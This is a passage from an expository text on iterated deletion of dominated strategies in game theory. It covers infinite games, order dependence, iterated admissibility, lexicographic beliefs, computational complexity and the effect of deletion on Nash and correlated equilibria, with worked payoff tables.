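| **U** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **M** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 2.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 | 2.1, 1 |

R always gives Bob 0, while an even mixture of L and C gives him 2, 2 and 1 against the three rows, so the first round deletes R. No other pure strategy is ever deleted, because each is a best response to some belief about the strategies that remain. Ann's best response is U to L, M to C, and D if she thinks L and C are equally likely. Bob's best response is L to M and C to U.

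Now suppose the procedure deletes mixtures as well. The even mixture of U and M gives Ann 2 against L, 2 against C and 4 against R. D is better against L and C but worse against R. The payoffs against L and C add up to 4 for U and for M, and to 4.2 for D, so a mixture that beats the even one against both L and C must use D. But any use of D lowers the payoff against R below 4, so the even mixture survives the first round.

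Once R is deleted, D strictly dominates the equal mixture of U and M, because D gives Ann 2.1 and the mixture gives her 2. The second round deletes every mixture that uses both U and M, because moving a small probability *ε* from each of them to D raises Ann's payoff by 0.2*ε* in both remaining columns. Mixtures of U with D and of M with D survive, as does every mixture of Bob's two remaining columns. The procedure then stops, one round later than the procedure for pure strategies.

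One extra round is always enough, because deleting mixtures never leads to further deletions. One mixture dominates another exactly when it does better against each pure strategy an opponent might use, and deleting an opponent's mixtures leaves all the surviving pure strategies available. Once the pure strategies stop changing, one more round removes every mixture that is dominated in the final game.

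Suppose Ann tosses a coin to choose between U and M. Both rows survive every round, so her choice looks compatible with common belief in rationality to an experimenter who sees only the row she plays. But the strategy of tossing the coin survives only one round. A rational Ann could use it if she thought Bob might play R, but not if she were certain that he was rational.

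## Games with infinitely many strategies

Many models let a player choose any number in a range, such as an output or a price. Deletion can work well in such games. Suppose two firms make the same product and each chooses an output between 0 and 1. Costs are zero, and the price is 1 minus total output, even when that makes it negative. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). Producing *z* instead would change its profit by

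(*z* − *x*)(1 − *y* − *z* − *x*).

If *z* is 1/2 and *x* is higher, both factors are negative whatever the rival does, so the change is a gain. An output of 1/2 therefore strictly dominates every higher output. Each output *x* from 0 to 1/2 is the best response to a rival output of 1 − 2*x*, so the first round deletes only the outputs above 1/2 and leaves each firm with the interval [0, 1/2].

If the rival produces at most 1/2, an output of 1/4 strictly dominates any lower output, since both factors are then positive. The second round therefore leaves [1/4, 1/2]. If the rival produces at least 1/4, an output of 3/8 strictly dominates any higher output, so the third round leaves [1/4, 3/8]. The best response to *y* is (1 − *y*)/2, so the range of best responses is half as wide as the range of rival outputs, and each round halves the interval. After ten rounds it is 1/1024 wide. The only output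 that belongs to every interval is 1/3, which is the best response to itself. Deletion leads to the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each firm earns 1/9, but no finite number of rounds reaches it. Both firms would earn 1/8 if each produced 1/4, but the fourth round deletes that output.

With a third firm, deletion stops after one round. That round again leaves [0, 1/2], because 1/2 still dominates every higher output. But each firm now has two rivals, whose combined output can be anything from 0 to 1, and any output *x* up to 1/2 is a best response if each rival produces 1/2 − *x*. Very low outputs were deleted in the two-firm game because a single rival could produce at most 1/2 after the first round. Two rivals can together produce 1, and the best response to that is to produce nothing. The only equilibrium has each firm producing 1/4, yet common belief in rationality allows any price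 from 1 down to −1/2.

### A game in which every choice is dominated

Now suppose Ann is the only player. She names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every choice is strictly dominated by a higher one, so deleting all dominated choices at once leaves nothing. But the procedure may delete only some of them in each round. Crescenzi (2026), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, describes a sequence that removes everything above 1/2 in the first round and everything below it in the second. Only 1/2 is left, and the same method could leave any other number between 0 and 1 instead.

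The remaining number is an equilibrium of the reduced game only because Ann has no alternative there. In the original game she could do better by naming 3/4, and no choice is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a spurious equilibrium.

The proof for finite games relied on each deleted strategy being dominated by some mixture of survivors, but in Ann's game there may be no such mixture. A round that deletes every number above 1/2 deletes 3/4 and every number that dominates it. If 3/4 is then restored, Ann has a better choice than 1/2, which cannot happen in a finite game.

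Requiring every deleted strategy to have a dominator that survives the round does not help. The first round could delete Ann's numbers above 1/2 up to and including 3/4, the second those up to 7/8, the third those up to 15/16, and so on. Each deleted number is dominated by one that survives that round, but no number above 1/2 survives all the rounds. A further round can then delete everything below 1/2. Crescenzi proves that this stricter rule, which comes from Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel, always allows the same final results as the ordinary one, provided the procedure may continue after an infinite sequence of rounds.

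Adding the missing endpoint would fix Ann's game, since 1 would dominate everything else. But deletion can fail even when the top choice is available. In an example from Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, two producers each choose an amount above 0 and up to 100. Each earns the amount chosen, except that both earn 0 if both choose 100. Any lower amount is dominated by one between it and 100, while 100 is the best response to anything lower. Deleting all dominated amounts leaves both producers at 100, earning nothing, although either could gain by switching to any other amount. The result also depends on the order of deletion. If only the first producer's lower amounts are deleted first, the second producer faces 100, and every amount the second producer could choose is then dominated. Deletion can end with any one of those amounts, or with none.

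### When ordinary deletion is safe

*When Order Matters for Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 1999) showed that the order of deletion can affect the result in infinite games. *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 2002) gave conditions that prevent this and other failures. Its strongest result is that if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, the final game is never empty and is the same whatever the order of deletion. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points, as the interval from 0 to 1 does when it includes both ends. Payoffs are continuous if they never jump as the strategies change. The output-setting game meets both conditions.

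A weaker condition on payoffs is enough to make the order of deletion irrelevant, though it does not guarantee that deletion reaches a non-empty final game. The strategy sets must still be compact, but each player's payoff need only be upper semicontinuous in that player's own strategy. This allows a payoff to jump up at a particular strategy, but not to drop below the level it approaches nearby. The two producers' game violates this condition because, when the rival chooses 100, a producer's payoff approaches 100 as its own amount rises towards the maximum, but is 0 at the maximum itself.

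The condition restores the missing step in the finite proof by ensuring that every dominated strategy has a surviving dominator. Suppose *b* dominates *a* against every combination of strategies the opponents have left. The set of strategies that do at least as well as *b* against each of those combinations is closed by upper semicontinuity, and it is compact because it is a closed part of a compact set. So it contains a strategy *c* that gives the highest payoff in the set against one chosen combination. This *c* dominates *a*, and nothing dominates *c*, because a dominator would also be in the set and would do better against the chosen combination. No earlier round can have deleted *c* either, because whatever dominated it then would still dominate it now that the opponents have fewer strategies.

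Dufwenberg and Stegeman prove that deletion cannot create spurious equilibria if best responses always exist. As in a finite game, a player's best response to surviving strategies must also survive, so every equilibrium of the reduced game is an equilibrium of the original.

### Letting deleted strategies count

Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, repair the procedure by deleting a strategy if any of the player's original strategies, even one already deleted, dominates it against the opponents' remaining strategies. They consider only pure strategies as dominators. They interpret deletion as narrowing what players can expect of each other without removing any of their options. Ann can still name 3/4 after the procedure has deleted it, so 3/4 can still be used to eliminate 1/2, and every number is deleted.

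The new rule gives the same final result in every game, whatever the order of deletion. Suppose two sequences of deletion end in the sets *D* and *E*, and the sequence leading to *E* deletes a strategy in *D*. When it first does so, all of the opponents' strategies in *D* are still present, so the dominating strategy does better against every one of them. The rule would then allow the same deletion from *D*, which is impossible because *D* has nothing left to delete. So *E* contains all of *D*, and by the same argument *D* contains all of *E*. Every Nash equilibrium survives for a similar reason, since no alternative does better against the others' equilibrium strategies.

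The final result may be empty, as in Ann's game and the two producers' game. Apt takes this to mean that the players have no rational strategy. That conclusion is awkward, but it is better than recommending 1/2 because an analyst happened to delete the other numbers first.

Chen, Long and Luo also show that their rule can leave spurious equilibria. Two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. If both choose at least 1/2, each gets 1. A player who chooses *x* below 1/2 gets 1 + *x* if the other's number is strictly between 2/3 and 5/6. In all other cases, a player gets the number they chose. Every number below 1/2 is dominated by a slightly higher one that is also below 1/2. Once these are deleted, both players always get 1, so every remaining outcome is an equilibrium of the reduced game. In the original game, a player who expects the other to choose 3/4 does better by choosing 0.4, which gives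 1.4. Any number closer to 1/2 but still below it gives more, so no best response exists. Chen, Long and Luo prove that their rule creates no spurious equilibria exactly when best responses exist at every equilibrium of the final game. No spurious equilibria can arise if deletion leaves each player a single strategy.

The ordinary rule is easier to use, because one can forget a strategy after deleting it. Crescenzi shows that it gives the same result as the rule of Chen, Long and Luo exactly when every set at which the ordinary procedure can stop is completely bounded. A set of remaining strategies is completely bounded if, whenever an original strategy dominates a strategy in the set, an undominated original strategy also dominates it. The two rules always agree in finite games, in compact games with upper semicontinuous payoffs, and in quasisupermodular games, where, roughly, a higher choice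 by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others.

Crescenzi also shows that deletion can give the wrong result even when every order gives the same one. One player chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, the other from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and both may also choose 1. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both get 0 if both choose 1. At first only 0 is dominated, then only 1/2, then only 2/3, and so on. Only one order is possible because there is never more than one strategy to delete. Deletion leaves both players choosing 1 and receiving 0, although either could get more by switching to any of their other positive numbers. Under the rule of Chen, Long and Luo, no strategies survive.

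Other work has looked for weaker conditions. Patriche (2013), in *On the maximal reduction of games*, identifies a class of games with discontinuous payoffs in which the order of deletion does not affect the result, and extends the analysis to dominance by mixed strategies. *Pathologies of iterated strict dominance revisited* (2025) finds that restricting which strategies count as dominated reduces spurious equilibria but not order dependence.

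### Prices and best responses

The same choice between rules arises when the procedure deletes strategies that are never best responses. In Apt's example, two firms set prices above 0 and up to 100. The cheaper firm sells a quantity equal to 100 minus its price, with no production costs, and the firms split the profit if they tie. If each firm is certain of the other's price, 50 is the best response to any price above 50. No price is a best response to a price of 50 or less, because undercutting the other firm raises profit, and a smaller cut always earns more than a larger one. Only 50 survives the first round.

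Pearce's definition compares 50 only with the remaining prices, so deletion stops there. Bernheim's compares it with all the original prices. Against a rival charging 50, a price of 49 earns 2,499 while 50 earns 1,250, so Bernheim's definition removes 50 too, leaving no prices. Under Pearce's definition, removing fewer prices in the first round can result in more being removed overall. If the first round removes only the prices above 50, no remaining price has a best response among those left, and the second round removes them all. Apt prefers Bernheim's definition for this reason, and proves that the two agree whenever every belief has a best response.

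Allowing uncertain beliefs changes the result again. Any price *p* below 50 is then a best response to the belief that the rival's price is spread evenly over a small enough range just above *p*. That range can lie entirely below 50, so all the prices below 50 survive. If prices must be whole numbers, however, the game is finite and deletion leaves both firms charging 1. At each stage, the highest remaining price is worse than the price just below it if the rival might charge the highest, and earns nothing otherwise. Without a smallest unit, there is no highest price below 50, so this argument does not apply.

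### Rounds after an infinite sequence

The game between the two output-setting firms already takes infinitely many rounds, and some games need further rounds after those. Chen, Long and Luo take an example from Dufwenberg and Stegeman in which a bettor joins the two firms and chooses between two bets. The first pays more if both firms produce exactly 1/3, and the second pays more in every other case. After any finite number of rounds, other outputs are still possible, so neither bet dominates the other. The first bet dominates the second only when 1/3 is the sole remaining output.

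Deleting the second bet therefore takes a round that comes after every whole-numbered round. That round starts with exactly the strategies that survived all the earlier ones. Mathematicians number such rounds with ordinals, which continue the count past the whole numbers, and call the procedure transfinite. Dufwenberg and Stegeman allow only one infinite sequence of rounds, so under their definition this game has no final result.

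The extra round can also be explained in terms of beliefs. For any finite number of orders of belief in rationality, the bettor can expect outputs very close but not equal to 1/3, and choose the second bet. No single expectation of this kind is consistent with every order at once, so under common belief in rationality she is certain that both firms will produce 1/3 and must choose the first bet.

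Such a game requires discontinuous payoffs. If the payoffs from the two bets varied continuously with output, the second could not be better at outputs arbitrarily close to 1/3 and strictly worse at 1/3. More generally, in a compact game with continuous payoffs, any strategy that is dominated after an infinite sequence of rounds is already dominated after some finite number of them. One infinite sequence is then always enough, a result that Apt traces to Bernheim.

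Other games need more than one infinite sequence of rounds. Suppose Ann and Bob each name a whole number or pass. Passing pays 1. The numbers are ranked from lowest to highest, with all the even numbers (0, 2, 4 and so on) below all the odd ones (1, 3, 5 and so on). A number pays 2 if it ranks above the opponent's number and 0 otherwise, including when the opponent passes. At first only 0 is dominated, because it can never win. Without 0, the number 2 can never win, and so on through the even numbers. Once all the even numbers are gone, 1 is dominated, and a second infinite sequence deletes the odd numbers, leaving both players to pass. Chen, Long and Luo use the same idea with all the numbers from 0 to 1, ranked so that every group of them has a lowest member. Their game needs uncountably many rounds, more than even an infinite list could contain.

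### Beliefs that support the survivors

In a finite game, every strategy that survives deletion is compatible with common belief in rationality. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, asks when this is still true in two-player infinite games. He repeatedly deletes strategies that are never best responses when compared with all the original strategies, until no more can be deleted. Each survivor is a best response to some belief about the opponent's surviving strategies, but common belief in rationality also requires a hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

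Building the hierarchy requires choosing a supporting belief for each of the opponent's strategies, which is easy when there are finitely many. When a player's belief is spread over a continuum of strategies, the choice must be measurable, meaning that the supporting beliefs vary with the strategy regularly enough for probabilities over them to be defined.

According to Zoble, Itai Arieli proved in 2010 that suitable hierarchies exist whenever payoffs are bounded and continuous, even if the strategy sets are not compact. Zoble extends the result to bounded payoffs that are limits of sequences of continuous functions, on strategy sets such as intervals. This covers many payoffs with jumps, including those of firms that undercut each other's prices.

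Zoble also shows that the result can fail for stranger payoffs, though economists are unlikely to encounter them in practice. His counterexample assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. All strategies from 0 to 1 survive in this game. Strategy 0 is a best response only to the belief that the opponent's choice is spread evenly over that interval. Every other surviving strategy is a best response only to certainty that the opponent will play one particular strategy. Zoble pairs these strategies with the opposing ones so irregularly that a player who chooses 0 cannot form a consistent joint belief about the opponent's strategy and the reason for it. Strategy 0 is therefore rationalisable but incompatible with common belief in rationality.

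### A checklist for the analyst

1. Check whether the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs continuous. If so, delete in any order. An unbounded set may also be harmless: if the two firms could choose any output from 0 upwards, 1/2 would still dominate everything higher, and the first round would leave the same closed interval.

2. If payoffs jump, find out where. With compact sets, the order is still irrelevant if no payoff drops suddenly at one of the player's own strategies.

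3. In any other game, compare each remaining strategy with all of the player's original ones, including those already deleted.

4. After an infinite sequence of rounds, test the remaining strategies again, since some may have become dominated only in the limit.

5. Test any equilibrium of the reduced game against the original strategies. *A Primer on Strategic Games* does this for two vendors who choose places along a street and serve whichever customers are nearest. Deleting strategies that are never best responses to a known location leaves both vendors in the middle, but a direct check is needed to confirm that this is an equilibrium.

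6. If nothing survives, try a fine grid of strategies. In steps of 0.01, the two output-setting firms are left with 0.33 and 0.34, close to the true answer of 1/3. Ann is left with 0.99, and finer grids bring her closer to 1, which the original game does not let her choose. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) develops a related method, which deletes weakly dominated strategies from finite approximations and studies the limits of their equilibria. For bounded payoffs, it always yields at least one.

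## Why weakly dominated strategies need different treatment

In a finite game, the order in which we delete strictly dominated strategies never affects the result. If we delete weakly dominated strategies as well, it can, even in a game as small as this one:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both of Ann's other rows. It ties with T against L and does better against R, and it ties with B against R and does better against L. Suppose we delete T first. R now gives Bob 1 against either remaining row, while L gives him 0 against B, so R weakly dominates L. Once we delete L, both of Ann's remaining rows give her 2 and Bob 1, so we can't delete anything more.

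Now suppose we delete B first. L then weakly dominates R, because R gives Bob 0 against T. After we delete R, both remaining rows give each player 1. Ann's payoff is therefore 2 or 1, depending on which of her two weakly dominated strategies we delete first. No strategy in this game is strictly dominated, so all six outcomes are rationalisable.

### The step that fails

The first half of the proof for strict dominance relied on the fact that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. A weakly dominated strategy can be a best response to a belief that gives some of the opponent's choices probability zero. If Ann thinks Bob will play L with probability *p*, she expects *p* from T, 2 − *p* from M and 2(1 − *p*) from B. M is better than T unless *p* is 1, and better than B unless *p* is 0. But if she is certain of L, T is as good as M, so it is also a best response. T and L form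 a best-reply set by themselves, and deleting T removes that set.

The other half of the proof still works. Whenever a round deletes a weakly dominated strategy, some mixture of the surviving strategies does at least as well against every combination of the other players' remaining strategies, so restoring the deleted strategy would never give the player a better reply than the best surviving one. So when no weakly dominated strategy is left, every remaining outcome is rationalisable in the original game. However, weak deletion can also remove rationalisable outcomes, including Nash equilibria such as T with L.

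The second proof of order independence fails too, because weak dominance is not hereditary. M weakly dominates B at the start, but M does strictly better than B only against L. If we delete T and then L, M no longer dominates B, so B survives.

### Caution against belief in rationality

Weak dominance has its own version of Pearce's lemma, which Halpern and Pass also credit to Pearce. A strategy is admissible, meaning not weakly dominated, exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability to every combination of the others' strategies. The argument for avoiding weakly dominated strategies is therefore based on caution, since a player who rules out no combination will never choose a weakly dominated strategy.

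Repeating the deletion undermines this reasoning. Consider the variant of the opening game in which Middle gives Ann 2 against Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bottom now dominates Middle only weakly. If we delete Middle anyway, the remaining deletions are the same as in the original game and leave only Bottom and Right. But against Right, Middle is as good for Ann as Bottom. Her only reason to avoid Middle was that Bob might play Left, and we concluded that he won't when we deleted Left. If Bob sees that she no longer has a reason to avoid Middle, he may expect it with probability 2/3 or more, and then Left is a best response.

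Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green write in their textbook, as quoted by Halpern and Pass, that assuming every strategy is possible "clashes with the logic of iterated deletion". *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) traces the problem to Samuelson (1992). If Ann is cautious, she must give every strategy of her opponent Bob a positive probability, but if she also believes he is rational, she must give some of them probability zero.

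The same conflict explains why the order mattered in the first game. Bob gets 1 from L unless Ann plays B, and 1 from R unless she plays T, so his best choice depends only on which of T and B is more likely. If Ann is rational and cautious, she would play either one only by mistake, and Bob can't tell from the game which mistake is more likely. Deleting T first amounts to assuming that B is more likely, and deleting B first amounts to assuming that T is.

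### Deleting everything at once

A common solution is iterated admissibility, which deletes all weakly dominated strategies of all players in every round. In the first game, it deletes T and B together and then stops, leaving M with either column. Bob gets 1 in both cases, and Ann gets 1 or 2.

Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, argue that this rule is more than a convention because it captures how players reason when it is common knowledge that everyone avoids weakly dominated strategies. They also show that, in finite games where players never forget what they knew or did, the result is the same whether players reason about each decision as the game unfolds or about complete plans in a payoff table. The rule is still the usual one, and *All Games Have Equilibria* defines iterated weak dominance this way.

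Deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once can leave several outcomes when a slower order would leave one. In an example from *A Primer on Strategic Games*, Ann chooses T or B and Bob chooses L, M or R. Bob gets 1 if they play T and L, and 0 otherwise. Ann gets 1 if they play T and M or B and R, and 0 otherwise. L weakly dominates both M and R, and deleting them together leaves Ann indifferent between T and B. If we delete only R, T weakly dominates B, and deleting B and M then leaves T with L. The *Primer* takes this as a reason not to delete all weakly dominated strategies at once. But the slower order works only by treating M as a possible mistake by Bob and R as an impossible one. Deleting only M first can lead to B with L instead.

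The result of iterated admissibility can also depend on strategies that nobody would choose. Suppose Bob has a third column, X, in the first game. X always gives him −1, so it is strictly dominated. It gives Ann 1 from T and 0 from M or B. Because T is now Ann's best row against X, the first round deletes only B and X. The second round deletes T and R, leaving M with L and a payoff of 1 for Ann. If X instead gave Ann 1 from B and 0 from T or M, the procedure would end at M with R, and she would receive 2. By contrast, adding a strictly dominated column never changes the result of iterated deletion by strict dominance. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) describes a game in which adding strategies changes the surviving payoffs from 3 and 6 to 4 and 3.

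### One weak round, then strict rounds

Iterated admissibility can also rely too heavily on the players knowing each other's payoffs. Suppose Ann can stay at home, or go out and try to meet Bob at the opera or the football. Bob chooses a venue without knowing what she has done.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Home** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Opera** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

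Home strictly dominates Opera for Ann. Once Ann's Opera strategy is deleted, Football weakly dominates Opera for Bob, because the two give him the same payoff if Ann stays at home and Football gives him more if she goes to the football. Deleting Bob's Opera strategy leaves him going to the football, and Ann then does best to join him. Iterated admissibility therefore leaves only the outcome in which both go to the football.

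But suppose Bob is almost certain that Ann will stay at home. His choice then matters only if she goes out, and he may think that she would most likely do so because she loves opera and the table has her payoffs wrong. In that case he should go to the opera.

*Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) shows that small doubts of this kind justify only one round of weak deletion, followed by rounds of strict deletion. The first round is safe because players know their own payoffs. Later rounds depend on what they know about other players' payoffs, and a small doubt can reverse a weak dominance relation but not a strict one. In Ann and Bob's game, this procedure deletes only Ann's Opera. Four outcomes remain, including those in which she stays at home because she expects Bob to go to the opera.

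Dekel and Fudenberg prove that the surviving outcomes are exactly those that iterated admissibility can approach in games with ever smaller doubts about payoffs. In their proof, each player is either "sane", with the payoffs in the table, or "crazy", and indifferent between all strategies. For example, suppose both players are sane with probability 0.99, only Ann is sane with probability 0.005, and only Bob is sane with probability 0.005. A sane Bob then thinks that Ann is crazy with probability 1/199. No strategy is ever dominated for a crazy Ann, so Bob can always expect a crazy Ann to go to the opera. If he is sure enough that a sane Ann would stay at home, Opera is his best response, and no round of weak deletion removes it.

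The procedure gives less precise predictions than iterated admissibility. It allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, which Nash equilibrium rules out. (In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated.) The first round also relies on players knowing their own payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg note that only strict deletion is justified if others might know more about a player's payoffs than she does. Frick and Romm, in *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty*, argue that when the original game already contains uncertainty about the state of the world, the procedure's justification depends heavily on how one models the players' remaining doubts.

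### Beliefs with ranked levels of likelihood

Brandenburger and colleagues instead try to reconcile caution with belief in rationality. In their model, a player holds a primary hypothesis about what the others will do, a secondary one that she considers infinitely less likely, and perhaps further ones, each infinitely less likely than the last. She compares her strategies under the primary hypothesis and uses the next one only to break ties. In the variant of the opening game, Ann's primary hypothesis can be that Bob will play Right, and her secondary one that he will play Left. Bottom and Middle tie under the primary hypothesis, so she chooses Bottom because it does better under the secondary one. She doesn't choose Top, even though it gives her 4 against Left, because it is worse under her primary hypothesis.

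A player "assumes" that an opponent is rational if she considers him infinitely more likely to be rational than not. A rational player must also be cautious, meaning that her hypotheses together cover everything the others might do. Ann can therefore assume that Bob is rational and still take his mistakes into account.

Assuming rationality at every order isn't enough to justify iterated admissibility. In the opera game, suppose Ann expects Bob to go to the opera, with the football as her secondary hypothesis, so she stays at home. Bob expects her to stay at home, with the opera as his secondary hypothesis and the football as his third. He is indifferent between the venues if she stays at home, so his secondary hypothesis leads him to choose the opera. If the model allows only these beliefs, going to either venue would be a mistake for Ann, so Bob can consider either mistake more likely.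 Each can then assume that the other is rational, that the other assumes this too, and so on, yet they play Home and Opera, which iterated admissibility rules out.

Bob's ranking must change if the model also allows for an Ann who expects him to go to the football. It would be rational for that Ann to go too, whereas no cautious belief could justify her going to the opera. Bob must therefore consider it infinitely more likely that Ann goes to the football than to the opera. Brandenburger and colleagues call a model complete if it includes every ranked belief that rules nothing out and at least one belief that rules something out. In a complete model, a strategy survives *m* + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility exactly when a rational player with *m* orders of assumed rationality could choose it.

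They also found that, under certain conditions, a complete model in which beliefs vary continuously can't satisfy all the infinitely many orders at once. *Common assumption of rationality* shows that other complete models can, so the impossibility is less damaging than it first appeared. *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption* (2016) objects instead to the requirement that the hypotheses at different levels hardly overlap, because it finds no compelling basis for this in behaviour.

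Halpern and Pass don't use infinitely small probabilities. In their account, a strategy survives a round only if it is a best response to some ordinary belief that gives positive probability to everything the others could still do at that stage. Bottom passes the first round because it is a best response if Left and Right are equally likely, and it passes the last because it is a best response to Right. Middle is also a best response to Right, but it fails the first round. However, the supporting belief may change from round to round, so the account doesn't give Ann a single belief that explains her choice.

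*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) extends the idea of ranked likelihood to games in which players observe earlier moves. Heifetz and colleagues introduced prudent rationalisability in 2021 for games in which players may be unaware of some available actions. De Vito defines it using beliefs with infinitely small probabilities and proves that, in every round, it selects the same strategies as iterated admissibility.

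Suppose Bob now learns whether Ann has gone out before he chooses a venue, but not where she has gone. At first, he believes that she is rational and cautious, which leaves Home and Football. De Vito requires him to consider each of these strategies, not just the two together, infinitely more likely than Opera. If she goes out, he therefore concludes that she has gone to the football. This is an instance of the best rationalisation principle, under which players explain a surprising move by attributing to the other player the most sophisticated reasoning consistent with it.

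These accounts show that iterated admissibility can be coherent, but they don't answer Dekel and Fudenberg's objection. They treat the payoffs as known and allow only an infinitely small chance of a mistake. If Bob seriously thinks there is a 1 in 199 chance that Ann's payoffs are different, that chance outweighs any infinitely small one, and his conclusion about the football no longer follows. When the payoffs are estimates, it is safer to delete weakly dominated strategies for one round and only strictly dominated ones after that.

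### When the order stops mattering

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identify games in which the order of deletion does not matter. In Apt's statement of the condition, whenever a player's switch between two strategies leaves that player's payoff unchanged against some combination of the others' strategies, it must also leave every other player's payoff unchanged. If this holds, every order of weak deletion that continues until no weakly dominated strategies remain leads to the same game, apart from the names of strategies and any duplicates that give every player identical payoffs.

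The first game violates the condition only when Ann plays M. Bob then gets 1 from either column, but Ann gets 1 if he plays L and 2 if he plays R. If we reduce both of her payoffs of 2 to 1, the condition holds and both orders of deletion give each player 1. The opera game already satisfies the condition, because the only tie is between Bob's venues when Ann stays at home, and she gets 2 either way.

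Zero-sum games always satisfy the condition, because two outcomes that give one player the same payoff also give the other the same payoff. According to the working-paper version of *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, games that unfold over time also satisfy it if their payoffs are generic. In such a game, two plans usually tie because they lead to the same ending, and therefore to the same payoffs for everyone.

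In other games, one can restrict deletion to weakly dominated strategies whose ties with the dominating strategy are also ties for the other players. Marx and Swinkels call this nice weak dominance and prove that the order of deletion doesn't matter, again apart from names and duplicates. In the first game, this rule deletes T and B but neither of Bob's columns, and the remaining game includes the payoffs from both of the original orders. More generally, Marx and Swinkels show that nice weak deletion gives an upper bound on what any order of weak deletion can leave.

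### How hard it is to find the right order

If the order of deletion matters, a computer may have to search through many orders, because one deletion can make another impossible. Deciding whether some order removes a given strategy is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether some order leaves each player with a single strategy. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2010), in *On Iterated Dominance, Matrix Elimination, and Matched Paths*, report that this is true even with two players, two payoff values and dominance by pure strategies only. With strict dominance, the corresponding questions can generally be answered in polynomial time.

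In two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, both questions about weak deletion can be answered efficiently, but deciding whether some order leads to a given reduced game is still NP-complete, according to Brandt and colleagues. They also study games in which a player's payoff depends on how many of the others choose each strategy, not on who they are. They prove that deciding whether weak deletion can solve such a game is NP-complete with three strategies per player, and they leave the two-strategy case open. If all players also have the same payoff function, the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of strategies.

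Deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once removes the need to search through different orders of deletion. Pauly shows that, for two players and dominance by pure strategies, a computer can then decide in polynomial time whether a given strategy is deleted.

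## Deleting strategies before applying another solution concept

Deleting strictly dominated strategies does not change a finite game's rationalisable outcomes, but analysts often delete them before finding something else, such as the game's Nash equilibria or a forecast of how error-prone people will play. This is legitimate only if the second solution concept gives the same answer in the reduced game as in the original. Nash and correlated equilibrium do, but several other well-known concepts do not, because their results also depend on strategies that no rational player would choose.

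### Equilibria that survive deletion

Deleting strictly dominated strategies removes no Nash equilibrium. Let *G* be a finite game, and let *G*′ be the game left after one round of strict deletion. In a Nash equilibrium of *G*, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to what the others do. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so the equilibrium uses none of the deleted strategies and is still available in *G*′. It is still an equilibrium there because the players have no new alternatives.

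Deletion doesn't create equilibria either. As shown earlier, every deleted strategy is strictly dominated by a mixture of surviving strategies. In an equilibrium of *G*′, no such mixture gives a player more than the equilibrium payoff, so a deleted strategy would give less. The equilibrium of *G*′ is therefore also an equilibrium of *G*. The same argument applies to each further round. This is why the search for equilibria in Bernheim's game could ignore a₄ and b₄.

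In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of strategies from a distribution *p* that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. Following the recommendation must be optimal after every recommendation. As Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, writes the condition, for any two strategies *a* and *b* of the same player,

Σ_c *p*(*a*, *c*) [*u*(*a*, *c*) − *u*(*b*, *c*)] ≥ 0,

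where *c* runs over the combinations of the others' strategies. Suppose the device sometimes recommends a strictly dominated strategy *d*. Averaging the conditions for *a* = *d* over the strategies *b* in a dominating mixture *q* gives

Σ_c *p*(*d*, *c*) [*u*(*d*, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)] ≥ 0.

But every bracket is negative and at least one *p*(*d*, *c*) is positive, so this is impossible. The device therefore never recommends *d*, and deleting *d* loses no correlated equilibrium. Deleting *d* also creates no new one, because after any recommendation in *G*′, switching to *d* would give less than switching to a mixture of surviving strategies, which gives no more than obeying.

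With weak deletion, the proof that no equilibria are created still works for both concepts, with "at most" in place of "less than". The proof that none are lost fails, because a weakly dominated strategy can be a best response. In the game where M weakly dominated both T and B, weak deletion removed the equilibrium T with L. The reduced game is still finite, so it has at least one Nash equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Weak deletion is therefore acceptable only when finding one equilibrium is enough.

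A looser form of correlated equilibrium does not survive even strict deletion. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides before hearing the recommendation whether to obey it or to commit to one fixed strategy. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 9, 10 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

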